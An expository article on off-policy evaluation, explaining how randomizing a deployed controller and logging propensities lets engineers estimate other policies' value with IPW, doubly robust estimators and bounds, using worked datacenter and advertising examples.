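# Randomizing a deployed controller so that later policies can be evaluated from its logs

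## Why a controller's logs may not show how another policy would do

A controller is any system that makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, such as a program that picks the advertisement on a web page or one that decides when to restart a broken server. Most controllers log what they did and what happened next. People who want to change how a controller decides would like to use that log to work out how the new way would have done, before they try it on real users or machines. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation (OPE). If the controller always does the same thing in the same circumstances, the log usually contains too little information for this. Letting the controller occasionally do something else, with small probabilities that it records, can fix the problem, but some decisions will be worse in the meantime.

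Some datacenter controllers watch for machines that have stopped responding. *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems* (Lecuyer, Lockerman and colleagues, 2017) studies one at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Such a controller might either reboot the machine at once, which is its default, or wait nine minutes and reboot only if the machine hasn't recovered. If it always reboots at once, the log contains only the outcomes of immediate reboots, so nobody can tell which machines would have recovered on their own after three minutes.

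Azure had the opposite default, a wait of ten minutes, which happened to make alternatives easier to evaluate. Its logs recorded when each machine came back, so engineers could also work out what would have happened with any shorter wait. For most decisions, the log shows only the outcome of the action taken. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a website that records whether a visitor clicked on the ad it showed, but has no such data for the ads it didn't show. Similarly, a doctor sees how a patient did on one treatment, but not how the patient would have done on the others.

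The *situation* (many papers write *context*) is the information the controller has when it chooses an action, such as the age of the machine. The *action* is what the controller does, and the *reward* is a number that measures how well that turned out. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Always reboot at once", for example, gives one action probability 1. The *policy value* is the average reward a policy would earn if someone ran it. The *production policy* is the one in ordinary use before anyone adds randomization. The *logging policy*, or behaviour policy, is the one that ran while the log was recorded, and the *target policy* is the one whose value people want to estimate. The *propensity* is the probability that the logging policy gave, in that situation, to the action it took.

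### Weighting five logged decisions

Suppose the engineers now let the controller choose at random. On new machines it waits half the time, and on old machines a third of the time. The reward is the share of the next half hour in which the machine works. A reboot takes fifteen minutes, so rebooting at once earns 0.5. New machines recover by themselves after three minutes, so waiting earns 0.9 on them. Old machines don't recover, so the controller waits nine minutes, then spends fifteen on the reboot, and earns 0.2. The numbers are invented, but five rows of the log might look like this:

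| Machine | Action | Propensity | Reward | Weight if the target always waits | Weight × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| new | reboot | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| new | wait | 1/2 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| old | reboot | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| old | reboot | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| old | wait | 1/3 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |

A policy of always waiting would have an average reward of (2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2)/5 = 0.48 on these five machines, which is worse than the 0.5 from always rebooting. Yet the two rows in which the controller waited have an average reward of 0.55. This average is too high because the controller waited more readily on new machines, where waiting works. New machines are two fifths of the machines but account for half of the waits.

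Inverse propensity weighting (IPW, also called inverse propensity scoring or IPS) corrects for this. It multiplies each reward by an *importance weight*, which is the target policy's probability for the logged action divided by the propensity, and then averages over all N rows:

V̂ = (1/N) Σ [π_target(a|x) / π_log(a|x)] · r

Here x is the situation, a the action, r the reward, and π(a|x) the probability that a policy takes action a in situation x. The single wait on an old machine had a propensity of 1/3, so it counts three times, once for itself and once for each of the two old machines that the controller rebooted. The weighted rewards add up to 2.4, and dividing by five gives 0.48, which is the correct value. The same rows can also be used to evaluate a different target policy, such as one that waits on new machines and reboots old ones. The wait on the new machine keeps its weight of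 2, each reboot of an old machine gets a weight of 1.5, and the estimate is (1.8 + 0.75 + 0.75)/5 = 0.66. This is also correct, and it is higher than the value of either simpler policy.

These rows are unusually neat because each action appears exactly as often as its probability predicts. In a real log it won't, so the estimate will be off, sometimes by a lot, but the errors average out to zero, which is what statisticians mean by *unbiased*. *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019) gives a short proof. In a given situation x, the logging policy takes action a with probability π_log(a|x), and a row with that action contributes the reward times π_target(a|x)/π_log(a|x). The expected contribution is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times its expected contribution. The π_log terms cancel, leaving the sum of each action's expected reward times the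 probability that the target policy would take it, which is the target's expected reward in that situation. Averaging over situations gives the policy value.

Individual rows can still look absurd. *Exploration for Evaluation and Optimization* (Langford, 2017) gives an example in which the logging policy takes an action a quarter of the time and the action earns 0.5. Each row in which the policy took the action contributes 2 to the estimate, although no reward can exceed 1, and every other row contributes 0. The average is a quarter of 2, or 0.5, which matches what the action earns.

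The proof also assumes that the situations come from a fixed distribution and that each decision is separate from earlier ones. Agarwal and Kakade point out that, strictly speaking, the estimate describes what would have happened during the logging period. It predicts later results only if conditions stay the same.

### Overlap

The cancellation in the proof fails if π_log(a|x) is zero for an action the target policy would take. The *overlap* condition rules this out by requiring the logging policy, in every situation, to give positive probability to each action the target policy might take there. Actions that no target policy will ever take can have propensity zero.

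Without overlap, the formula still produces a number, but it can be dangerously misleading. If the controller always reboots and the target always waits, every row has weight 0 and the estimate is 0, whatever waiting would have earned. Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008), in *Exploration Scavenging*, call evaluation "hopeless" in such a case. They also proved that trying every action often is not enough. Their example has two equally common situations, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. The logging policy takes action 0 in situation 0, where it earns 0, and action 1 in situation 1, where it earns 1, so each action fills half of the log. The target does the reverse. Its value is 0 if both untried combinations earn 0, and 1 if both earn 1. The logs are identical either way, so no estimator can be reliable, however much data there is.

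Agarwal and Kakade note that if the logging and target policies systematically disagree in some fraction of situations, a bias of about the size of that fraction is in general unavoidable.

### Filling the gaps with a model

An alternative, the *direct method*, is to fit a model that predicts the reward of each action in each situation, and to average its predictions for the actions the target policy would take. This method needs no propensities, but its predictions are guesses where the log has no data.

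Langford gives a small example of how such guesses go wrong. A deployed policy always takes action 1 in situation 1, for a reward of 0.8, and action 2 in situation 2, for a reward of 0.2. A fitted model predicts a reward of 0.5 for both untried combinations, but the true rewards are 1 for action 2 in situation 1 and 0.3 for action 1 in situation 2. A controller that acted on these predictions would switch to action 1 in situation 2, and retraining on the logged reward of 0.3 would correct the prediction. In situation 1 it would stay with action 1, because 0.5 is less than 0.8, and would never try action 2, which yields 1. Retraining a controller on its own log tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates.

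The *doubly robust estimator* combines the two approaches. It starts from the reward model's prediction for the target's action and adds a correction, the importance-weighted difference between the logged reward and the reward the model predicted for that row. Dudík and colleagues show that the result is unbiased if either the reward model or the propensities are accurate. A good model also reduces the variance, since the weights then multiply small differences instead of whole rewards. The estimator doesn't solve the problem of missing overlap, because where the controller never took the target's action, there is no logged reward with which to correct the model's prediction.

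Malmir, Radwan and colleagues at Meta report in *Beyond IPS* (2026) that in advertising systems with several stages, propensities are typically neither logged nor well defined, because auctions, filters and business rules alter the ranking model's choice. They therefore use the direct method, which relies on a reward model's predictions, and give extra weight in that model to the logged ads the candidate policies would favour. By their analysis, more data eventually removes the other errors but not the error on ads that appear rarely or never in the log, and they recommend a live test for candidates with many such ads.

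### A/B tests, bandit algorithms and stray noise

An A/B test also randomizes, splitting users between the current system and a known candidate and comparing the averages. Few methods judge that one candidate better, because the candidate actually runs. But *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) notes that someone has to build the candidate completely, each test typically takes a couple of months, and tests must share limited traffic. Because an A/B test randomizes which policy each user gets, data from one policy's share of traffic normally helps evaluate only that policy. Randomizing actions instead lets each row help evaluate every policy that might have taken the same action, including policies nobody has thought of yet. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) gives the figure of a billion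 policies evaluated with the amount of data needed for 21 A/B tests. The error bounds for such comparisons get worse as the smallest propensity shrinks, so a controller that randomizes very little loses much of the advantage.

Langford, Strehl and Wortman observe that if a company has rotated through several policies, and the choice of policy did not depend on the situation, its logs can still be used to evaluate any new policy that, in each situation, picks an action one of those policies would have picked.

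Bandit algorithms also randomize, and may well record their propensities, but they do it to learn which actions give high rewards and so raise their own total reward. As evidence builds up against an action, a typical bandit algorithm tries it less. This helps the algorithm earn more reward but can make later evaluation harder, because next year's candidate policy may use exactly the actions that the algorithm has nearly dropped. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) distinguish logging policies for OPE by their aim, which is to make later estimates accurate while keeping rewards acceptable in the meantime. A simple scheme that can serve either purpose is to pick an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise follow the controller's default. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the default action has a propensity of 0.95 and the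 alternative 0.05.

Some systems make random choices without recording the probabilities. Redis, which keeps frequently used data in memory, samples items at random when it has to discard something. Lecuyer and colleagues consider such randomness a wasted resource, since engineers can sometimes recover the probabilities afterwards by reading the code or fitting a regression to the log. Their method worked on the Azure machines, but much less well on caching and on distributing requests among servers, where one decision affects the next. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, go further and treat a system that took one action on Monday and another on Tuesday as if it had chosen between them at random. This works only if the two days were alike, and errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the estimate of the policy's value.

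It is safer to record the situation, the action and its probability together at the moment of decision, as Agarwal, Bird and colleagues recommend. They had seen logging go wrong on the news site MSN, where editors sometimes lock a story in place and override the controller. If the log records the story that finally appeared, it pairs the editors' choice with the probability of the controller's choice.

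### From survey sampling to search advertising

The weighting comes from survey statistics. A survey office may sample some people or firms more heavily than others, and then has to correct its estimates for the imbalance. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, weighted each unit in inverse proportion to its chance of being in the sample. De Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* that this result and a similar one by Hansen and Hurwitz from 1943 showed that unequal chances still allow unbiased estimates, as long as the chances are known and none is zero. The matching conditions for a controller are recorded propensities and overlap, and the outcomes of the actions it didn't take correspond to the answers of people the surveyors didn't interview.

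Medical statisticians later worked on estimating the value of treatment rules, mostly from observational data, and web companies began working on the problem in the 2000s. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) used Yahoo data to test a method that keeps only the rows where the logged action matches the one the candidate policy would choose. With K equally likely actions, the method discards (K−1)/K of the log. The paper also acknowledges that choosing actions uniformly at random may be unrealistic where user satisfaction is at stake.

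Bottou and colleagues used a gentler randomization on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. An ad has to reach a minimum score, the reserve, to appear in the prominent space above the search results. For each page in the experiment, the system multiplied these reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The researchers used 22 million pages, collected over five weeks, to estimate how higher or lower reserves would have changed clicks and revenue. They also ran a separate group of pages with reserves about 18% lower, and the measurements there closely matched the estimates. The random reserves slightly increased the number of prominent ads compared with pages that had no randomization, and made no significant difference to clicks or revenue. The same log could also be used to evaluate an untried policy in which reserves varied with the search query.

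### The price of a usable log

Bing's randomization did little harm partly because a modest change to a reserve has only a mild effect. Other alternatives do more harm. In the datacenter example, every wait on an old machine loses 0.3 of reward compared with rebooting at once. A controller that waits on a third of old machines loses 0.1 per old machine on average, and each of those waits enters the estimate for "always wait" with a weight of 3. If it waits on one old machine in a hundred, the loss falls to 0.003, but each wait then has a weight of 100, and the estimate depends on a handful of rows. Randomizing less therefore makes the estimate noisier, unless logging runs longer to make up for it.

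The accuracy of an evaluation also depends on which actions the logging policy tends to choose. Douglas and colleagues simulated a choice among 10,000 actions, with a target policy that used only the ten best. A thousand rows from a logging policy that used only the ten actions with the highest estimated rewards gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 rows spread evenly over all 10,000. But the smaller log suits targets that favour much the same actions, and would be useless for a target that used only some of the other 9,990.

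## How the amount of randomization sets the error of the estimate

Suppose a controller makes 10,000 decisions, each of which either succeeds (a reward of 1) or fails (a reward of 0). To keep the arithmetic simple, the situation is always the same. The default action succeeds 70% of the time. An alternative succeeds 60% of the time, but the engineers don't know that yet, and they want to evaluate a target policy that always takes it. They can let the controller take the alternative with probability 0.02, 0.1 or 0.5. Each use of the alternative loses 0.1 successes on average, so they would lose about 20, 100 or 500 successes over the whole log. They can then use the log to estimate the target policy's value, which is 0.6.

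### Bias and variance

The *bias* of an estimate is how far off it is on average, and its *variance* measures how much it varies by chance from one log to another. The *mean squared error*, which is the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth, equals the square of the bias plus the variance. The *standard error* is the square root of the variance, and chance moves an estimate by less than two standard errors about 95% of the time.

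Douglas and colleagues work out both parts for IPW. Without overlap, IPW in effect counts the rewards of the missing actions as zero, so the estimate is too low by whatever the target would have earned from them:

Bias = −Σ_x Pr(x) Σ_{a never logged in x} π_target(a|x) · μ(a,x)

Here Pr(x) is how often situation x comes up, and μ(a,x) is the probability that action a succeeds in it. If the controller never takes the alternative, the bias is −0.6, however long the log is. Any positive probability of taking it, even one in a million, removes the bias.

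The variance is a different matter. Each row contributes its weight times its reward, and averaging N independent rows divides the variance of one row by N. The variance of one row is the average of its square minus the square of its average. A success with action a contributes (π_target/π_log)² to the square, and this happens with probability π_log · μ. One π_log cancels, which leaves, for a single situation,

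Variance = (1/N) · [Σ_a π_target(a)² · μ(a) / π_log(a) − V²]

where V is the target's value. For several situations, Douglas and colleagues average this expression over them. That omits one further term, the variation in the target's value from situation to situation, but the logging policy has no influence on it.

Small probabilities make the error larger because π_log is in the denominator. Halving the probability halves the number of rows that contribute to the estimate, but it doubles their weights and so quadruples the squared weights. The first term of the variance therefore doubles. In the example with a probability of 0.02, the controller takes the alternative about 200 times and succeeds about 120 times. Each success has a weight of 50, so the estimate is about 120 × 50/10,000 = 0.6. By chance there could be 131 successes instead, and the estimate would be 0.655. The formula gives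 a variance of (0.6/0.02 − 0.36)/10,000, and so a standard error of 0.054.

| Probability of the alternative | Successes lost | Standard error, IPW | Standard error, self-normalized IPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 0.054 | 0.035 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.009 | 0.007 |

If the controller runs the alternative with probability 0.02, two standard errors come to 0.11, so the engineers can't reliably tell that the alternative is worse than the default, but they can at a probability of 0.1. Running the alternative every time would give a standard error of 0.005 but result in 1,000 fewer successes.

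They could also log for longer. With a probability of 0.02, it takes about 52,600 decisions to match the accuracy that 10,000 decisions give at 0.1. The total loss is then about 105 successes, compared with 100 at 0.1, so the lower probability here only spreads about the same loss over more decisions.

### Self-normalized weights

Part of IPW's error is avoidable. With a probability of 0.02, the controller would take the alternative 200 times on average, but 214 times would not be unusual. If 60% of those 214 trials succeeded, IPW would give 0.642, because the alternative came up 7% more often than expected. *Self-normalized* IPW divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. That sum is also 7% too large, so the two errors cancel and the estimate is 0.6.

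In this example, self-normalized IPW is the success rate among the rows with the alternative, and its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or 0.035. Plain IPW would require a probability of nearly 0.05 to match that, so self-normalizing cuts the required randomization by more than half at this level. To reduce the standard error from 0.035 to 0.015, the engineers still have to raise the probability to 0.1 or log five times as many decisions.

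Self-normalization, which divides by the sum of the weights, adds a small bias because that sum is itself random. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) reports its effect for policies that rank items. In one condition with extreme weights, self-normalization cut the variance of a weighted estimator from 313.7 to 6.5 and raised the squared bias from 1.0 to 4.0. In a milder condition, the mean squared error fell only from 1.51 to 1.36.

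### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted observations that would be about as informative as the weighted log. The usual formula is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is the importance weight of each row. If all weights are equal, this is N. In the example with a probability of 0.02, about 200 rows have a weight of 50 and the others have 0, so the effective sample size is (200 × 50)²/(200 × 50²) = 200. At 0.1 and 0.5 it is 1,000 and 5,000. The five machine rows in the previous section had weights of 2 and 3 and three zeros, which gives 25/13, or about 1.9.

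*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, derives the formula by finding the number of direct observations of the target that would give the same variance as the self-normalized estimate. The derivation assumes that the rewards are unrelated to the weights, which is one of several approximations examined in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018). If rewards vary most in the rows with large weights, the log is less informative than its effective sample size indicates.

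The effective sample size also depends on the target policy. For a target that randomly uses the alternative in only a tenth of decisions, the same log at 0.02 gives an effective sample size of about 7,500 and an IPW estimate with a standard error of 0.006, much smaller than 0.054. But this policy is worth 0.69, only 0.01 less than the default, so the engineers are no better able to tell which of the two is better.

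The formula also doesn't detect missing overlap, because it uses only the logged rows. If the controller never tried the alternative at weekends, the formula could still give a value that looks acceptable, based on the weekday rows.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested such warning signs in 540 simulated settings with a *probability floor* of 0.02, meaning that the logging policy gave every action at least that probability. When the logging policy strongly favoured actions that the target did not, IPW was off by more than 10% in 32% of the settings, up from 8%. The correlation with IPW's actual error was −0.41 for effective sample size, 0.42 for the share of the target's choices without support in the log, and 0.35 for the largest weight. These measures are useful warnings, but a team can't use them to estimate the size of the error.

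If every action has the same floor, the effective sample size for any single action is at least about N times the floor. The same product also appears in other problems. In *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) study ranges meant to contain each action's outcome a set percentage of the time, such as 90%, even for actions the controller rarely takes. They prove that the error in this percentage shrinks with the square root of N times the floor, and that no method in a broad class can improve on this rate. With a floor of 0.001, a standard method that ignored propensities produced 90% ranges that contained only about 42% of the outcomes for the action where they performed worst.

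### Clipping large weights

Replacing each weight w with min(w, M), called *clipping*, also reduces the variance. It introduces a bias because the capped rows no longer represent all the decisions they should.

Clipping is a bad choice in the worked example because every row that contributes to the estimate has the same weight. A cap of 25 halves the standard error to 0.027 but also halves the estimate to 0.3. Clipping helps when a few rows have very large weights and represent only a small part of the target's value. Suppose the controller takes the alternative with probability 0.1 in 99% of situations and with probability 0.001 in the remaining 1%. Those rare situations contribute 1% of the target's value but half of the variance, and the standard error without clipping is 0.034. A cap of 10 reduces the standard error to 0.024 and makes the estimate too low by only 0.006.

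The cap is hard to choose because the engineers can estimate the variance from the log but not the bias. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) describes this as a hard problem without good practical solutions. Some newer estimators shrink large values smoothly instead of capping them. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues, 2025) tests one on artificial data in which very large values are common and the true mean is 1. With 1,000 observations, the mean squared error was 0.06, against 1.02 for a plain average. However, the bias was 0.16 with both 10 and 10,000 observations. This matters when logging continues for a long time, because a larger log reduces the variance but not the bias from a fixed setting.

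### What a reward model adds

The doubly robust estimator uses the weights only to correct a reward model's errors. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, give its mean squared error, for known propensities and a model fitted on separate data, as 1/N times the sum of these terms:

- the average of w²σ², where σ² is the variance of the reward when the situation and action are fixed
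- the variance of the target's value across situations
- the variance that comes from multiplying the model's errors by the weights.

Plain IPW is equivalent to using a model that always predicts zero. In the worked example at 0.02, the reward noise contributes 0.24/0.02 = 12, and the model's errors contribute 49 times the squared error of its prediction for the alternative. For IPW, this second contribution is 49 × 0.36 = 17.6. A model that predicts 0.5, which is wrong by 0.1, reduces this contribution to 0.5 and the standard error from 0.054 to 0.035. A perfect model would reduce the standard error only slightly further. A mediocre model therefore provides most of the benefit, but in this example self-normalization does the same.

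The doubly robust estimator gains more when success depends on the situation. Suppose the alternative succeeds 95% of the time in half of the situations and 25% in the other half. The average is still 0.6, and self-normalized IPW has the same standard error of 0.035. A doubly robust estimator with an accurate model lowers it to 0.024, about the same as plain IPW with five times the randomization. The remaining error comes almost entirely from noise in the rewards, which no model can predict and which large weights multiply.

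Dropping the weighted correction, as the direct method does, also removes this noise, but the estimate then includes no check on whether the model is right. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) compares the methods on about 10,000 recommendations from the online fashion shop ZOZOTOWN, where the target's true click rate was 0.00420. The direct method's 95% interval ran from 0.00438 to 0.00474 and missed the true rate. The intervals from IPW, self-normalized IPW and the doubly robust estimator contained it, but they were too wide to be much use, at about 20 times the width of the direct method's interval and nearly twice the click rate.

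Wang and colleagues propose SWITCH, which keeps the weighted estimate where weights are small and uses only the model's prediction where they exceed a threshold. It picks the threshold that minimizes the sum of the estimated variance and the largest squared bias the model could cause. On ten classification data sets converted into decision problems, the version that combined SWITCH with the doubly robust estimator did best overall. In the worked example, any threshold below 50 would make the estimate rely entirely on the model's predictions.

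### How low the error can go

Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, split IPW's mean squared error into V₁/N, which comes from noise in the rewards, and V₂/N, which comes from the random choice of actions. At 0.02 in the worked example, V₁ is 12 and V₂ is 17.6. They prove that, in large logs, no estimator can guarantee an error below V₁/N without knowing more about the rewards. For N = 10,000, this limit is a root-mean-square error of 0.035, which self-normalized IPW already achieves. To reduce the error further, the engineers need more trials of the alternative, or information about the situation that helps predict whether it succeeds.

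Li and colleagues study an estimator that takes the average reward of each action and weights these averages by the target policy's probabilities. In the worked example, this is the same as self-normalized IPW. It also equals IPW with the observed frequency of each action in place of its true propensity. In large logs, the observed frequencies work better than the true propensities because they correct for actions that came up too often or too rarely.

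A small log may contain no trials of some actions. If the controller chooses the alternative with probability 0.02, there is a 36% chance that a log of 50 decisions contains no trial of it. With K actions and a log of up to about √K decisions, there is always some target on which every estimator can be badly wrong. For 10,000 actions, that limit is about 100 decisions. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 actions, the averaging estimator began to approach its limiting error only after about half as many decisions as there were actions.

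All this supposes that situations repeat often enough for averages to mean something. On a website, two visitors may never have quite the same history. Wang and colleagues prove that if situations practically never repeat, every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least

(average of w²σ² + average of w²R²) / (700 N)

where R is the largest possible expected reward. The R² term doesn't vanish even if rewards have no noise, because in the worst case the outcome in one situation reveals nothing about the next. IPW and the doubly robust estimator both match this bound up to a constant factor. The constant is large, however. With the weights of the worked example at 0.02, the bound only rules out errors below about 0.003, while IPW's is 0.054. It is informative about how error grows with the weights, and much less so about its size. A good reward model can also beat the bound in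 practice, since real rewards usually have some pattern to learn.

### One log, many candidates

The same rows can serve other targets, and the error grows surprisingly slowly with their number. Agarwal and colleagues consider K policies, rewards between 0 and 1, and a log in which every action has a propensity of at least ε. With probability 1 − δ, all K estimates are at the same time within about

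√(C · log(K/δ) / (εN))

of the true values, where C is a small constant. The logarithm is there because the chance of a large error falls exponentially as the log grows. With K policies, the chance that at least one estimate is badly off is at most K times the chance for a single policy, and a moderate number of extra rows makes up for that factor. At δ = 0.05, going from one policy to a billion makes the bound only 2.8 times as wide.

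If the engineers instead split the traffic K ways, each policy gets N/K rows and the bound grows roughly with √(K/N), apart from the same logarithm. Ignoring constants, the randomized log is better when there are more than 1/ε candidate policies, which is 50 at ε = 0.02 and 10 at ε = 0.1. With 10,000 possible actions, ε can't exceed 0.0001, so the randomized log is better only with more than 10,000 candidates, unless they all choose from a few actions that the controller logs more often.

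A/B tests can also be more accurate than this comparison assumes. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) introduces estimators that use one group's data to help evaluate another group's policy where the two policies overlap. These estimators substantially reduce the error when the policies are similar, and are equivalent to the ordinary comparison of averages when there is no useful overlap.

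The bound covers single decisions. Where each decision affects the next, the weights of successive steps multiply, and the error can grow much faster.

### When logging an action makes the estimate worse

Judged by mean squared error alone, it is sometimes better never to log an action. IPW then in effect reports zero for it, and the squared error from doing so can't exceed 1. The variance from logging it very rarely has no such limit. Douglas and colleagues prove that giving action a a positive probability in situation x lowers the error if

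π_log(a|x) > 1 / (μ(a,x) · (N · Pr(x) + 1))

In the worked example, the threshold is 1/(0.6 × 10,001), or about 0.00017. At that probability, the controller would take the alternative fewer than two times in 10,000 decisions, and even the lightest randomization in the table is far above the threshold. If the situation came up only once in a thousand decisions, the threshold would be 0.15. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an action below the threshold may still be worth logging, depending on the rest of the policy.

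Rare rewards also raise the threshold. Suppose the action is showing an ad that 1% of visitors click, and the target policy always shows it. With 10,000 visitors, the threshold is about 0.01. If the controller shows the ad with probability 0.005, IPW has a standard error of 0.014, whereas never showing the ad and estimating a click rate of zero gives an error of only 0.01. Never showing the ad therefore gives a lower mean squared error, but the estimate would be zero even if half of visitors would click, so it is useless for making decisions.

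Douglas and colleagues give a more extreme case, with ten actions and a single decision to log. Choosing uniformly at random gives a worst-case mean squared error of 9. Always taking the first action gives an error of only 1, but the engineers learn nothing about the other nine actions. Douglas and colleagues therefore require overlap in most of their analysis and minimize the variance among logging policies that satisfy it.

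In some simulations without this requirement, leaving actions out makes the estimate more accurate. With 100,000 actions and a target policy that used 200 of them, several logging policies chose evenly among the top-ranked actions. The one that gave the most accurate estimate used 181 actions when the log had 1,000 rows and 249 when it had 100,000. More rows reduce the variance, so there is less to gain from leaving actions out, while the bias from a missing action stays the same.

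## What can be estimated when nothing was randomized

There are good reasons to leave a controller deterministic. Random choices can expose users, patients or machines to worse decisions now, in return for a better estimate for a later decision that may never come up. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, point out that when the stakes are high and some actions are undesirable, trying every action at random can be unethical or far too expensive. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies Under Deterministic Logging Policies*, write that large companies often run deterministic rankings because choosing at random among a huge number of items is inefficient and risky. A deterministic controller is also easier to debug, since the same input always produces the same decision.

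The log of a controller that never randomized can still be useful. Most candidate policies are small changes to the production policy, and wherever the two agree, the log already contains the outcome. For the remaining situations, engineers can bound the possible rewards, look for unplanned variation, fit a reward model, or run a simulation. They can then A/B test the one or two candidates that look best. If this finds good policies reliably, they don't need to randomize every day's decisions as well.

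### Bounds on the missing rewards

Suppose a candidate policy would choose the same action that a deterministic controller logged in 80% of situations, and the average reward in those situations was 0.7. They contribute 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 to the candidate's value. The log has no outcomes for the candidate's actions in the other 20%, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, those situations contribute between 0 and 0.2. The candidate's value is therefore between 0.56 and 0.76. Economists call these limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who described them in 1990. Apart from chance error in the 0.7, they are correct whatever the missing rewards are.

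The width of the bounds is the share of situations in which the policies disagree, multiplied by the range of possible rewards, so a longer log doesn't narrow them. The bounds also can't be used to tell whether the candidate is better or worse than the production policy. The production policy earns the same 0.56 where the two policies agree and between 0 and 0.2 where they disagree, so its value lies within the candidate's bounds. This is true for every candidate, so the bounds of any two candidates overlap and can't be used to rank them.

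They do limit the risk of switching. If the production policy also earned 0.7 in the situations where the two policies disagree, the switch would lose at most 0.14 and gain at most 0.06. A candidate that disagrees in only 1% of situations can't lose more than 0.01, and engineers may be willing to try it on that basis.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander get narrower bounds by assuming that an action's expected reward changes smoothly from one situation to the next. Suppose a datacenter controller waits on machines up to two years old and reboots older ones at once. A candidate policy would wait on machines up to three years old, so the two differ only on machines aged between two and three, which are 20% of the total. Suppose also that the expected reward of waiting is 0.7 for machines just under two years old and changes by at most 0.1 per year of age. The expected reward of waiting on the machines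 where the policies differ is then between 0.6 and 0.8, and the candidate's value is between 0.68 and 0.72. If rebooting those machines earned 0.5, the production policy's value is 0.66, so the candidate is better.

In general, the lower bound for action a in an untried situation x is

max over logged situations x′ of [μ̂(a,x′) − L · d(x,x′)]

where x′ runs over the situations in which the controller could take action a, μ̂ is the reward that a fitted model predicts there, d is the distance between the two situations, and L is the most that the expected reward can change per unit of distance. The upper bound is the minimum of μ̂ + L · d. If rewards can't go below 0 or above 1, neither can the bounds. The calculation uses the model only where the log has data to support it, and the allowance for error grows with the distance from that data.

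Khan and colleagues tested this on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page, where Yahoo had picked articles uniformly at random. They kept only the visits that fitted a more cautious policy, which showed some users only articles likely to do well. They then evaluated policies that applied this restriction to fewer users, and compared the results with estimates from the full random data. With L = 1, the bounds were 73.5% narrower than the Manski bounds for the policy that differed most from the log, and 91.5% narrower for the one that differed least. L = 1 is quite a weak assumption here, because each user feature ran from 0 to 1, so two users at opposite ends of a single feature could still have click probabilities of 0 and 1. The reward model's predictions alone would have overestimated the policies' values.

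Khan and colleagues suggest asking how smooth the rewards would have to be for a decision to be right, rather than fixing L in advance. In the Yahoo data, one policy was certain to have a click rate of at least 4.5% if L was at most 0.5, and people who know the site can judge whether that limit on L is plausible.

They also tried values of L that were too small, on a yeast protein data set they had converted into a decision problem. With L = 2, the method produced an interval that contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 86% of simulations with 5,000 rows but in only 9.5% with 10,000. In the larger logs, the fitted rewards usually changed faster than L allowed even among the logged situations, so no valid bounds existed. With L = 3, the success rate rose from 65% with 1,000 rows to 97% with 10,000.

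A log can therefore show that L is too small but not that it is large enough, because rewards may change much faster where the controller never tried the action. This is a serious problem in practice because engineers often put a threshold where they expect something to change, such as the age at which disks start to fail, so smoothness is least plausible where the method needs it.

The bounds also become loose when situations have many features, because few logged situations are then close to the ones that matter. With d features, the mean squared error of an estimated bound shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−2/(d+2)), and no method can do much better. With eight features, halving that error takes about 32 times as much data. If the controller never took a particular action in any situation, the log contains no rewards for that action, and only the Manski bounds are available.

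### Assigning papers to reviewers

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) applied similar bounds to data from two computer science meetings. Conference software scores each pair of reviewer and paper by how similar the paper is to the reviewer's own work, how keen the reviewer is to read it, and sometimes whether their subject areas match. It then picks the assignment with the highest total score. The organizers had randomized this step so that colluding reviewers couldn't be sure of getting each other's papers, and no reviewer had more than about a 50% chance of getting any particular paper. Even with this randomization, many pairs that a different scoring rule would have chosen had no chance of occurring.

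The researchers wanted to know whether other scoring rules would have found reviewers who reported more expertise. Besides smoothness, they tried assuming *monotonicity*, meaning that if one pair scores at least as high as another on every measure, and higher on at least one, its expertise is no lower. Among the observed pairs they could compare this way, the assumption held about 80% of the time at a workshop with 95 papers and 76% at AAAI 2022, an AI conference with 8,450. Their method adjusts the reported ratings as little as possible until none violate the assumption, then finds the highest and lowest values the missing ratings could have.

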